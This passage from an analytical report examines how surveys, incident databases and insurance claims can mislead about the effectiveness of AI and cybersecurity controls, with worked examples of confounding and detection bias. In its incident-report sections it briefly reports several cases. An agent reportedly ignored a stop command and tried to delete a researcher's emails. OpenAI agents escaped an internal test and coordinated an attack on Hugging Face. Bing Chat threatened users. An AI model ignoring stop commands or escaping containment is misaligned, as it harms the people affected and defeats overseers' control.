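| All organizations | 126 | 476 | 602 | 21% |

A fall from 32% to 4% is a relative reduction of 87%. That would be an extraordinary result for any safeguard, and it is not a credible estimate of the effect.

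The main problem is that interviewees judged whether their controls were "proper" after the breach, and people whose AI system has just been broken into are unlikely to say yes. Access controls that did nothing could therefore still produce IBM's headline. Suppose that 40% of the 126 victims, or about 50 organizations, had access controls, the same share as in the whole sample. If 40 of those organizations decided in hindsight that their controls had not been proper, 116 of the 126 (92%) would report lacking proper controls.

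The 40% comes from a question about whether an organization applied any access controls to AI models and data. An organization with weak controls could truthfully say both that it had access controls and that it lacked proper ones, so the table may put some organizations in the wrong row.

The table also counts organizations that don't use AI as organizations without controls. They can't suffer a breach of their AI, so including them lowers that group's breach rate and makes the controls look less effective than they are. If 100 of the 361 organizations in that group didn't use AI, the breach rate among the rest would be 44% instead of 32%.

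Surveying only breached organizations can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose that of 1,000 firms without a security program, 100 are breached, 20 of them through AI. Another 1,000 firms have a program that halves every kind of breach, so 50 are breached, ten of them through AI. A study of only the breached firms would find that AI was involved in 20% of breaches in both groups, and the program would look useless. If the program instead prevented nothing but helped firms notice twice as many ordinary breaches (160 instead of 80), AI would be involved in 20 of the 180 known breaches, or 11%, and the program would seem to have nearly halved the risk.

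The 4% is also based on only about ten organizations. In 2025, 13% of 600 organizations reported an AI-related breach, and only about two of those (3%) had proper controls. Access controls very probably prevent some breaches, since many attacks depend on getting into a system without permission. The 92% adds almost nothing to this reasoning about how attacks work.

### A survey that includes firms without incidents

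*The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026) includes a better comparison for a similar control. Teleport, which sells software that manages access to computer systems, commissioned telephone interviews with 205 security leaders, including some whose firms had not had an AI-related incident. Among firms that gave AI systems more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of firms that limited access to what the task required. Teleport called this the survey's most important finding and recommended limiting access as the change with the highest return.

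The comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the firms. Those that give AI broad access may also use it for more tasks, so more can go wrong. Teleport similarly suggested that financial services had a high incident rate (84%) because the industry was further along in adopting AI. Firms that were confident in their AI deployment also had a higher incident rate than the rest (72% against 33%), but this doesn't show that becoming less confident would prevent incidents.

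The incident count is also imprecise. Across the sample, 35% of firms had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one but could not prove it. A security leader who thinks the company's AI has too much access may be quicker to suspect the AI when something breaks.

Still, confounding alone would not easily explain a difference this large. A single hidden factor would have to be at least 4.5 times as common among the firms with excessive access and also multiply the risk of an incident by at least 4.5. Doubtful incident reports could also account for some of the gap. Teleport's survey is a good reason to test limits on access, but it is weak evidence that they cut incidents by three-quarters.

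### The $1.93 million saving

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) advertises savings of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation in security. Organizations that used these tools extensively, 36% of the sample, had an average breach cost of $4.00 million, compared with $5.93 million for organizations that used none. The extensive users also took 215 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 280 for non-users. IBM (2026) announced that companies using the tools "cut breach costs", which presents the difference as an effect of the tools.

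The study does not adjust for organizational maturity, so some or all of the saving may come from better staff and bigger budgets. The 2025 edition found almost the same gap, with averages of $3.62 million and $5.52 million. This second result makes a fluke less likely, but it does not rule out confounding, which could have affected both years in the same way.

Other results in the 2025 edition make confounding look likely. IBM examined 30 factors one at a time and found that 21 were associated with lower breach costs, each by about $110,000 to $227,000. Those differences add up to nearly $3.8 million, more than three-quarters of the average cost of a breach. A company is unlikely to save that much by adopting all 21. More likely, well-run organizations have many of these factors at once, so the savings attributed to each overlap.

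The use of "quantum security tools", one item on the list, was associated with a saving of $197,000. If these tools protect data against future quantum computers, that protection can't have made breaches cheaper in 2024, when no quantum computer could break ordinary encryption. The organizations that bought them probably differed from the rest in other ways.

Average cost per breach is also a misleading measure of total harm. Suppose a group of companies has 100 breaches, half costing $2 million and half costing $8 million, for an average of $5 million. A tool that prevents 40 of the cheaper breaches saves $80 million but raises the average to $7 million. A different tool prevents no breaches, but it uncovers 50 minor ones, costing $1 million each, that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The average falls to about $3.7 million. Security AI is partly a detection tool, so this effect could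 explain some of IBM's gap.

### Surveys on responsible AI

Consulting firms link fewer or cheaper AI incidents to "responsible AI", their term for a company's policies, staff and controls for using AI safely. *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (Infosys, 2025) surveyed 1,502 executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Each company was scored against a benchmark Infosys created, and Infosys sells services to help clients become "leaders" on it. The leaders had 39% lower incident costs per AI project than the companies below them.

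Only 25 companies qualified as leaders, and Infosys gave no margin of error. Costs also did not fall steadily as scores rose. Leaders had costs of $10,700 per project, while "followers", which met about three-quarters of the standards, and "beginners", which met only a few, both had costs of $17,600. If each practice helped on its own, followers should have had lower costs than beginners. The severity results fit that expectation better, at 3.9 for leaders, 4.0 for followers and 4.7 for beginners on a seven-point scale.

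Dividing costs by the number of projects can also mislead, because the result can fall while total losses stay the same. A company that loses $800,000 on 45 projects loses about $17,800 per project. If it starts 30 more projects that lose nothing, the figure falls 40%, to about $10,700.

However, Infosys also found that companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggested that large teams handle more projects and detect more incidents, which is quite plausible. But the number of projects and incident detection also affect the comparison between leaders and other companies, and Infosys presented that difference in losses as a benefit companies could expect. The report's appendix acknowledges that the correlations have several possible explanations.

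EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that companies with defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks. In its survey of 975 senior executives, companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had an average of 4.5 out of 10 correct controls, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Companies often add controls after a disaster, but that can't explain this result because it would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Company size could explain it, since a large company can lose $10 million more easily than a small one. The executives' reports about controls may also be unreliable, since only 12% of them got all five right when EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks.

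How a survey defines an incident may affect the reported incident rate more than any control does. Infosys found that 95% of executives had experienced a problem with AI at their company in the previous two years, and EY found that 99% of companies had lost money because of AI risks. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organizations, found that roughly 8% reported AI incidents. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain a twelvefold gap. Infosys counted inaccurate predictions and poor explanations, which almost any company using AI will have encountered. Two groups of companies could therefore report quite different incident rates just because they understand "incident" differently.

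### How wrong self-reports can be

Respondents can also be wrong even when they are sincere and well informed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) compared software developers' beliefs about AI tools with what happened when they used them. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and the study randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

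Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

These developers were estimating something they had experienced directly, under both conditions. A security manager who estimates what a filter prevented has a harder job, because the prevented incidents never happened. The trial shows that experienced people can get even the direction of an effect wrong, but it measured working time, not harm, so its 39-point error can't be used to correct safety surveys.

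The trial is also out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup were probably too low. The developers' belief that AI saves them time may now be correct, but the follow-up can't show how much time it saves.

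In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated smaller increases in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had given very high figures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

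### What surveys can establish

Surveys are much better at measuring what organizations do and know than what their controls achieve. IBM's study suggests that many organizations lack basic access controls on their AI systems, and EY's matching exercise tested executives' knowledge directly. Such findings are useful to a government considering a mandate, because a rule that nearly every company already follows will change little.

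Adoption figures can mislead without a breakdown. In IBM's study, the share of organizations without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% in 2025 to 68% in 2026. The rise came from organizations still writing a policy, whose share grew from 22% to 33%, while the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%. Because the two samples contained different organizations, the figures can't show whether any particular company made progress.

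A survey could provide much better evidence about a control's effects without becoming a trial. Researchers could ask organizations that use AI specific questions, such as which of their AI systems require multifactor authentication, before anyone knows which organizations will have a breach. They could then follow the same organizations for a year, including those that have no breach. Confounding would remain, but hindsight could no longer influence the answers about controls. If a year is too long to wait, researchers could compare recent victims with similar organizations that had no breach, using system records from before the breach to establish which controls were on.

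## Incident reports

An incident report describes one event, whereas survey respondents summarize their incidents from memory. A good report explains which system was involved, what it did and whom it hurt. A single report can disprove a claim that a control always works. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry for an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta after she had told it to stop. If the report is accurate, stop commands don't always work. It is harder to determine whether a control makes such events less common, and counting reports is a poor way to do so.

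### Where the records come from

In 2018, the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database. Its editors collect news coverage and combine stories about the same event into one numbered entry. The curator Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that they added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing the highest entry number to 1618. The largest groups of new entries were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25).

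Fourteen of those 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had seen reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns that clusters like this partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated catalogue, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early October 2026 it listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards. It relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, and AI writes the descriptions. The hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, include a speech in which the head of the technology investor SoftBank warned about superintelligence.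 The grouping is also imperfect, as two entries from consecutive days appear to describe the same fake video of the actress Janhvi Kapoor.

The OECD total is about 11 times as high as the AI Incident Database's numbering, largely because the two projects count different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Even with an agreed definition, editors would often be unsure what had happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details as unavoidable, which helps explain why so many entry titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

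Companies can provide details that journalists can't get, but they choose what to disclose. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report covered only 18 days, starting on June 26, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. The report therefore has a lot of detail about the agents but little about the controls meant to contain them.

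Other companies have disclosed less. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

### How a good control can look harmful

The number of incidents on record depends on three quantities:

Recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

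The last term is the chance that someone reports a detected incident. A control can change any of the three terms, but only a change in the first means it has prevented anything.

Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 incidents a year. Staff detect 30% of them and report every one they detect. The company could buy a monitoring tool that prevents some incidents and detects more of the rest, or adopt a disciplinary policy that prevents no incidents but makes staff afraid to report them.

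| | True incidents | Detected | Reported, if detected | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new control | 100 | 30% | 100% | 30 |
| Monitoring tool | 70 | 60% | 100% | 42 |
| Disciplinary policy | 100 | 30% | 50% | 15 |

The tool cuts actual incidents by 30%, but recorded incidents rise by 40%. The policy seems to have halved incidents. An executive who judged both by the incident log would cancel the tool and keep the policy.

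The company can correct for this by estimating the tool's detection rate separately. Reviewers could read a random sample of the agents' sessions in full, then check whether the tool had flagged each incident they found. If it had flagged 12 of 20 incidents, its detection rate would be about 60%, and the 42 recorded incidents would imply about 70 true ones. But with only 20 incidents in the sample, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which implies between 52 and 117 true incidents. The company would need a larger sample to be confident that the number had fallen from 100.

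Detecting an AI incident also requires recognizing that AI was involved. At a California legislative hearing in August 2026, a representative of the security firm Palo Alto Networks predicted that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks had been launched through a frontier AI model, according to CalMatters' transcript. A hospital may know that hackers stole its records but not whether they used an AI agent, and insurers face the same problem.

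### The missing denominator

TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Finding out whether AI became more dangerous to use would require dividing incidents by a measure of exposure, such as hours of use, users or deployments. When incidents rise by 50%, the rate per hour of use falls by a quarter if hours of use double, but rises by a quarter if they increase by only 20%.

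News reports rarely include figures on how much a system was used. Chatbot use certainly grew by more than 50% a year in that period, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. But the database also covers robotaxi crashes, wrongful arrests and voice-cloning scams, each of which needs its own denominator, so dividing total incidents by the number of chatbot users would be meaningless.

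The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator is the amount of news coverage, not the amount of use. If a series of product launches doubled the coverage of AI, the share would halve without anyone being safer. A related OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks which themes are growing. This is useful for studying press attention, which can change quite differently from harm.

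Press attention also affects the number of incidents recorded. TIME attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the same database, cautions that the true number is probably higher and that editors keep adding incidents to past years. One entry added in mid-2026 is about a June 2021 arrest in Maryland.

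The number of entries also depends on the editors' effort. They added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, an increase of 36%. Without the 15 entries about Kosovo, the increase would be 22%. Even that isn't a fair comparison, because Atherton's previous roundup describes similar searches of Balkan news sources.

An incident database, like IBM's study of breached organizations, contains only cases where something went wrong. Estimating a safeguard's effect therefore requires knowing the share of all systems that had the safeguard, as well as the share of incidents that involved it.

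### Legal fear and the incentive not to look

Companies are best placed to fill these gaps, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that product liability discourages them. A frank internal account of how an AI system hurt someone would help engineers prevent a repeat, but the victim's lawyers could also obtain it and use it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

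McGregor's explanation is based on eight years of conversations with companies and governments, not on a measurement of how many incidents go unrecorded. But it is plausible, and it would apply to detection as well as reporting, because a company that doesn't monitor its AI agents has fewer incidents to explain than an equally dangerous company that does.

Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability. That could well make products safer, but outsiders still couldn't check whether it had.

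Companies also have reasons to disclose incidents. McGregor argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, even the most responsible companies will be blamed for harm caused by the least responsible. Public attention can also change what companies reveal. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publicized further incidents in which AI agents had acted without authorization. The number of known cases rose sharply within weeks, but the count doesn't show whether agents were escaping more often, companies were looking harder, or companies had become more willing to disclose what they found.

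### What mandatory reporting adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text of the law, available from Counsel Stack, specifies four items for the reporting form:

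- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

None of these requires the developer to say which safeguards were in place, whether they worked, or how widely people were using the model. A developer could volunteer this information in its statement, but if only some do, the reports will be hard to compare.

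The public has not seen any results. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with lawmakers, but CalMatters (2025) explains that officials may first remove what companies call trade secrets. The law requires an annual summary of anonymized and aggregated information, starting on January 1, 2027. The State of California's page for these summaries showed none as of August 2026.

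It isn't clear how many reports there have been. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, the duty to report covers a limited set of incidents that occur outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the first summary lists no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell below the threshold, or that companies failed to report them.

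New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Because corrective measures follow an incident, describing them may not show which controls were in place beforehand. McGregor notes that the European and Californian duties apply only to the most serious cases, and that the infrastructure for collecting and analyzing reports on a large scale does not exist yet.

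These laws should make companies more likely to report serious incidents they know about. They will do less to improve detection, because the Californian deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that rarely checks for incidents will find few. The number of reports will probably also be too small to show a trend. If California recorded nine incidents over two years and the underlying rate had not changed, the split between the years would be at least as uneven as three and six about half the time.

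California may soon require developers to report more about incidents. After the attack, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The reports would be far more useful for judging controls if developers had to list the safeguards that were on, say whether each one worked and estimate how much people used the model.

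### Near misses and side effects

Advocates of AI incident reporting often point to aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how public databases, such as the one run by the US National Transportation Safety Board, contain the results of extensive investigations by specialists. Many people credit these databases with much of the improvement in airline safety. That is reasonable, but the databases' contribution is hard to quantify because aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades.

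American pilots and air traffic controllers also send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. These reports have exposed many hazards before anyone died. But NASA warns against inferring how common a problem is from the number of reports, since reporting is voluntary and some people are more likely to report than others.

Drug regulators treat reports of side effects in a similar way. In 1999, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine, US health officials recommended suspending its use. The reports justified acting quickly, but they could not establish how much the vaccine had increased the risk, because some babies develop the condition without it. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001) compared 429 babies who had the condition with 1,763 similar babies who did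 not, and estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case for every 5,000 to 10,000 babies vaccinated.

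## Cyber insurance claims and the problem of organizational maturity

Insurance claims avoid two weaknesses of incident databases. An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can divide incidents by the number of organizations at risk, and a claim usually means that somebody lost money. The samples can also be large. The *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) from At-Bay, an American company that sells both cyber insurance and security services, draws on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one policy in force for a year). Its competitor Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's claims rate was 1.54% in 2025.

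Organizational maturity can confound claims data and make a useless control look very effective. Most published studies do little to rule this out.

### Linking claims to controls

To compare claims from organizations with and without a control, researchers need to know which ones had it. Some use questionnaires, which can cover anything from staff training to backups, although the answers may be wrong. Others scan networks from outside, which doesn't rely on self-reported answers but misses internal controls.

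Both methods are better than asking victims about their controls after a breach, as IBM does, provided the information dates from before the incident. At-Bay collects this information when it sells a policy and updates it with regular scans. If a study uses questionnaires completed after an incident, some victims will already have tightened their security, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

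### Marsh McLennan's ranking

The insurance broker and consulting group Marsh McLennan published one of the most detailed comparisons in 2023. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched organizations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted warnings to insurers about events that had not caused an insured loss. Including these, 9.6% of organizations had an event during that period.

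For each control, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

Signal strength = risk of an event without the control / risk of an event with it

A signal strength of 1 means no difference in risk, and 2 means that organizations with the control had half the risk of those without it. If the control caused the whole difference, the relative risk reduction would be 1 − 1/signal strength.

| Control | Signal strength | Implied risk reduction | Organizations with the control |
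| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening (tools that enforce secure settings across systems) | 5.58 | 82% | 96% |
| Privileged access management (limits on administrator rights) | 2.92 | 66% | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security (protection for laptops and other devices) | 2.23 | 55% | 82% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 54% | 24% |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% | 89% |
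| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 36% | 53% |
| Multifactor authentication in all three areas covered by the questionnaire | 1.44 | 31% | Not published |

Marsh McLennan concluded that hardening did the most to prevent successful attacks, "by a wide margin". But 96% of organizations had it. If the overall event rate of 9.6% applies to the organizations that answered this question, about 8% of those with hardening had an event, compared with 45% of those without. The few organizations without hardening probably lacked many other security measures too, which could explain some of the difference.

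The group without hardening may also have been very small. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of organizations, but if there were 500, only 20 would have lacked hardening, and about nine of those would have had an event. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%.

The analysts tested each control without accounting for the others an organization had. They warned readers not to add or multiply the results, because organizations tend to adopt controls together. As with IBM's list of cost-saving factors, the 5.58 figure may therefore include the effects of several other controls.

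Two of the three questions on multifactor authentication had signal strengths below 1. Requiring it for all administrator accounts had a signal strength of 0.85, which taken literally means that organizations with this requirement had 18% more events. Marsh McLennan interpreted this as no discernible effect but treated values above 1 as evidence that a control lowers risk. If chance or other differences between organizations can produce a 0.85, they can also produce a 1.25 or a 1.44.

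### Email systems and exposed software

At-Bay's first ranking of email products, Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* (2023), shows that claims data can be useful but that a ranking explains little. It used data from about 40,000 policies issued over four years, mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. Among businesses without a separate email security product, the frequency of email-related claims was 0.07% for Google Workspace users, 0.14% for Microsoft 365 users and 0.19% for those running their own Microsoft Exchange servers.

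The Exchange figure also includes direct attacks on the server that may not have involved a malicious email. Counting these is reasonable, since a business that runs its own server takes on that risk, but the three figures don't measure quite the same thing. At-Bay adjusted for company size, industry and location, and called its results statistically significant, but did not publish the number of claims. If the frequencies are claims per policy, 40,000 policies would have produced only about 50 email claims, divided among at least nine products.

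Google hosts a copy of the original ranking on its website, but later rankings changed a good deal. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that Google Workspace still had fewer claims than Microsoft 365, but that its users' claim frequency had more than tripled in a year. Google's protections probably did not become three times worse, so much of the increase must have come from attackers, customers or chance. Tyra had already suggested that attackers might favor Microsoft 365 because more of the large, lucrative targets use it.

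Coalition's findings mostly concern software that its scanners can see. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review of 18 studies, reports these results from Coalition's 2023 claims report:

- policyholders with an unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim
- those using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely
- among businesses with revenue above $100 million, those running their own Exchange servers were 260% more likely

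Some of these relationships are probably causal, because ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's data and demand payment, scan the internet for these weaknesses. The size of the effects is much less certain. A business that still runs unsupported software has probably neglected other maintenance too, and one that hasn't moved its email to the cloud may have old, complicated systems that are hard to move and protect.

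At-Bay trusted its ranking enough to change its premiums, which is a strong sign that the products predict claims. But an insurer can set prices without knowing whether an email system causes claims or is just more common among careless businesses, while a business deciding whether to switch systems needs to know which is true. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to US insurance regulators, similarly says that correlation is enough for ordinary insurance, but that an insurer offering discounts for adopting a control has to understand causes.

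### What 18 studies found together

Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia, to try to rank controls by effectiveness. The studies covered 128 variables in total. Their methods varied too much to compare effect sizes directly, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that consistently ranked near the top across studies.

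A small attack surface (the systems and services that an attacker can reach) was most strongly linked to fewer incidents, followed by installing security updates quickly. Multifactor authentication, monitoring and identity management were also linked to fewer incidents, but their effects were smaller or varied more between studies. Woods and Seymour found little evidence about particular security products, and they argue against making specific controls compulsory.

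The top result partly reflects company size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company can reduce its exposure by closing unnecessary connections, but it can't give up most of its customers to do so.

The evidence for quick updates is more convincing because it agrees with what investigators know about how attacks work. But the studies behind it are not fully independent, since two that ranked quick updates second both involved Marsh and may have covered many of the same clients.

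*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* acknowledges that the studies it reviews define the same control in different ways, that past results may not hold when attackers change their methods, and that companies produced much of the evidence without outside review. Few of the studies could test causes, and the presentation to regulators summed up the methods as "No modern econometrics", meaning they lacked the statistical techniques economists use to separate causes from correlations. By then Seymour worked for Coalition, whose data the review used. Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that the best-performing measures were routine maintenance, which is hard to sell.

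### How a useless control can look effective

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and is studying a control that does nothing. Half are mature firms, with good staff and sound habits, and 2% of them have an incident each year. The other half are immature, and 10% have an incident each year. The control is popular among well-run firms, so 80% of the mature firms have it, compared with 20% of the immature ones.

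| | With the control | Without the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mature firms | 8 incidents in 400 firms (2%) | 2 incidents in 100 firms (2%) |
| Immature firms | 10 incidents in 100 firms (10%) | 40 incidents in 400 firms (10%) |
| All firms | 18 incidents in 500 firms (3.6%) | 42 incidents in 500 firms (8.4%) |

The control makes no difference within the row for mature firms or the row for immature firms. But when the rows are combined, firms with the control have 57% fewer incidents than firms without it, because most firms with the control are mature. The control's signal strength would be 2.33, which would rank third on Marsh McLennan's list.

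If immature firms have five times the risk of mature ones, as they do here, differences in maturity alone can't produce an apparent ratio above five. They therefore wouldn't explain the whole 5.58 for hardening, though a larger difference in risk could. Confounding can account for small effects much more easily. With the same two levels of risk, a control that had no effect would appear to reduce risk by 13% if 60% of the firms with it were mature, compared with 50% of the rest.

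The same thing could easily happen with AI safeguards. A company that pays for an output filter probably also employs more people to test its models and deals with complaints faster.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. In 2025, the claim frequency for At-Bay customers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million was nearly seven times that of customers with revenue below $25 million. Suppose 1% of small firms and 7% of large ones would have a claim without any protection, and a product halves both rates. If 80% of 1,000 large firms and 20% of 1,000 small firms buy it, 2.9% of buyers will have a claim, compared with 2.2% of non-buyers, so the product will appear to increase claims by almost a third.

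At-Bay similarly found in its own data that businesses with an email security product had more claims than those without one. Tyra refused to treat this as evidence against the products, because many businesses without them were too small to attract attackers. That was sensible, but the same kinds of hidden differences could also affect which product a business buys.

At-Bay also found that 60% of the victims of Akira, a ransomware group, had a leading endpoint security product. Like IBM's 92%, this figure covers only victims, so on its own it doesn't show whether these products reduce risk. If 82% of all customers had such a product, as in Marsh McLennan's sample, customers with one were about a third as likely to be Akira victims as those without.

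### Signs of confounding in real data

A control that seems to affect something it shouldn't is one sign of confounding. In a 2022 study by the security firms Arete and Cyentia, 69% of ransomware victims with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication helps keep attackers out, but it does not restore files they have already locked. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that the organizations with multifactor authentication were more mature and so better prepared to recover.

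This is probably right, but multifactor authentication may also have helped with recovery. Attackers often try to destroy backups before they demand money, and multifactor authentication on the backup system could stop them. The same study found no statistical difference in payment between organizations that had backups and those that did not. But organizations that were able to recover paid less often (65% against 84%), which fits the idea that having a control matters less than whether it works.

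Marsh McLennan's later *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) compared thousands of organizations' questionnaires with their claims and found that those that regularly practiced responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. This is similarly puzzling, because drills prepare people for what happens after an attacker gets in. Marsh McLennan attributes the result to "secondary benefits" of planning, such as better habits and stronger controls elsewhere. Drills might also help staff contain a break-in before it becomes serious enough to count. Or they may do nothing to prevent events, and organizations that find time for them may simply be better run. A 13% difference is small enough for that to explain all of it.

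The 2023 study's figures on security updates may also reflect organizational maturity. If every organization that aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week also aimed to fix critical flaws, the more dangerous category, as quickly, the published figures imply event rates of about 12% for organizations with neither target, 10% for those with a target for critical flaws only, and 5% for those with both. Adding the high-severity target is associated with the larger drop, even though it covers less dangerous flaws. Only 24% of organizations had this stricter target, and it seems likelier that they were unusually diligent than that the target itself did more good. But the review also notes that official severity scores are a flawed guide to danger, so the target could account for part of the difference.

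### Remedies and their limits

#### Comparing like with like

The obvious remedy is to stratify, comparing mature firms only with mature firms and immature firms only with immature ones. In the invented example, this removes the apparent benefit. Real firms aren't labeled mature or immature, so researchers have to estimate maturity from budgets, staffing or questionnaire answers.

Adjusting for a rough estimate of maturity removes only a small part of the bias. Suppose an assessor correctly rates 80% of firms as mature or immature, whether or not they have the control. Among firms rated mature, 2.5% of those with the control have an incident, compared with 6% of those without it. Among firms rated immature, the rates are 6% and 9.5%. Averaged over the two groups, the useless control still seems to prevent about 45% of incidents, compared with 57% before the adjustment.

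Adjusting for size and sector is easier, because insurers already record both, and the differences between At-Bay's revenue bands show how much size matters. But two manufacturers with the same revenue can have very different security teams. Dividing claims by both size and sector also leaves few in each group. Three revenue bands and nine industries make 27 groups, so 50 claims would average about two per group.

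Researchers can also adjust for too much. If drills lead organizations to strengthen other controls, as Marsh McLennan believes, comparing only organizations with equally strong controls would remove part of the drills' effect from the estimate.

#### Following firms over time

Another approach is to compare each firm's claims before and after it adopts a control. This accounts for fixed differences between firms, such as industry, but not for other changes a firm makes at the same time. For example, a new head of security may introduce six controls in one year. Firms also tend to buy protection just after an attack, and since attacks are rare, they would probably have had fewer claims the next year anyway.

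A comparison group is essential because threats change over time. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more security tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, because businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago. But if attacks tripled over that time, the tools could have prevented a third of incidents and the incident rate would still have doubled. Researchers would need to track similar firms without the tools over the same years.

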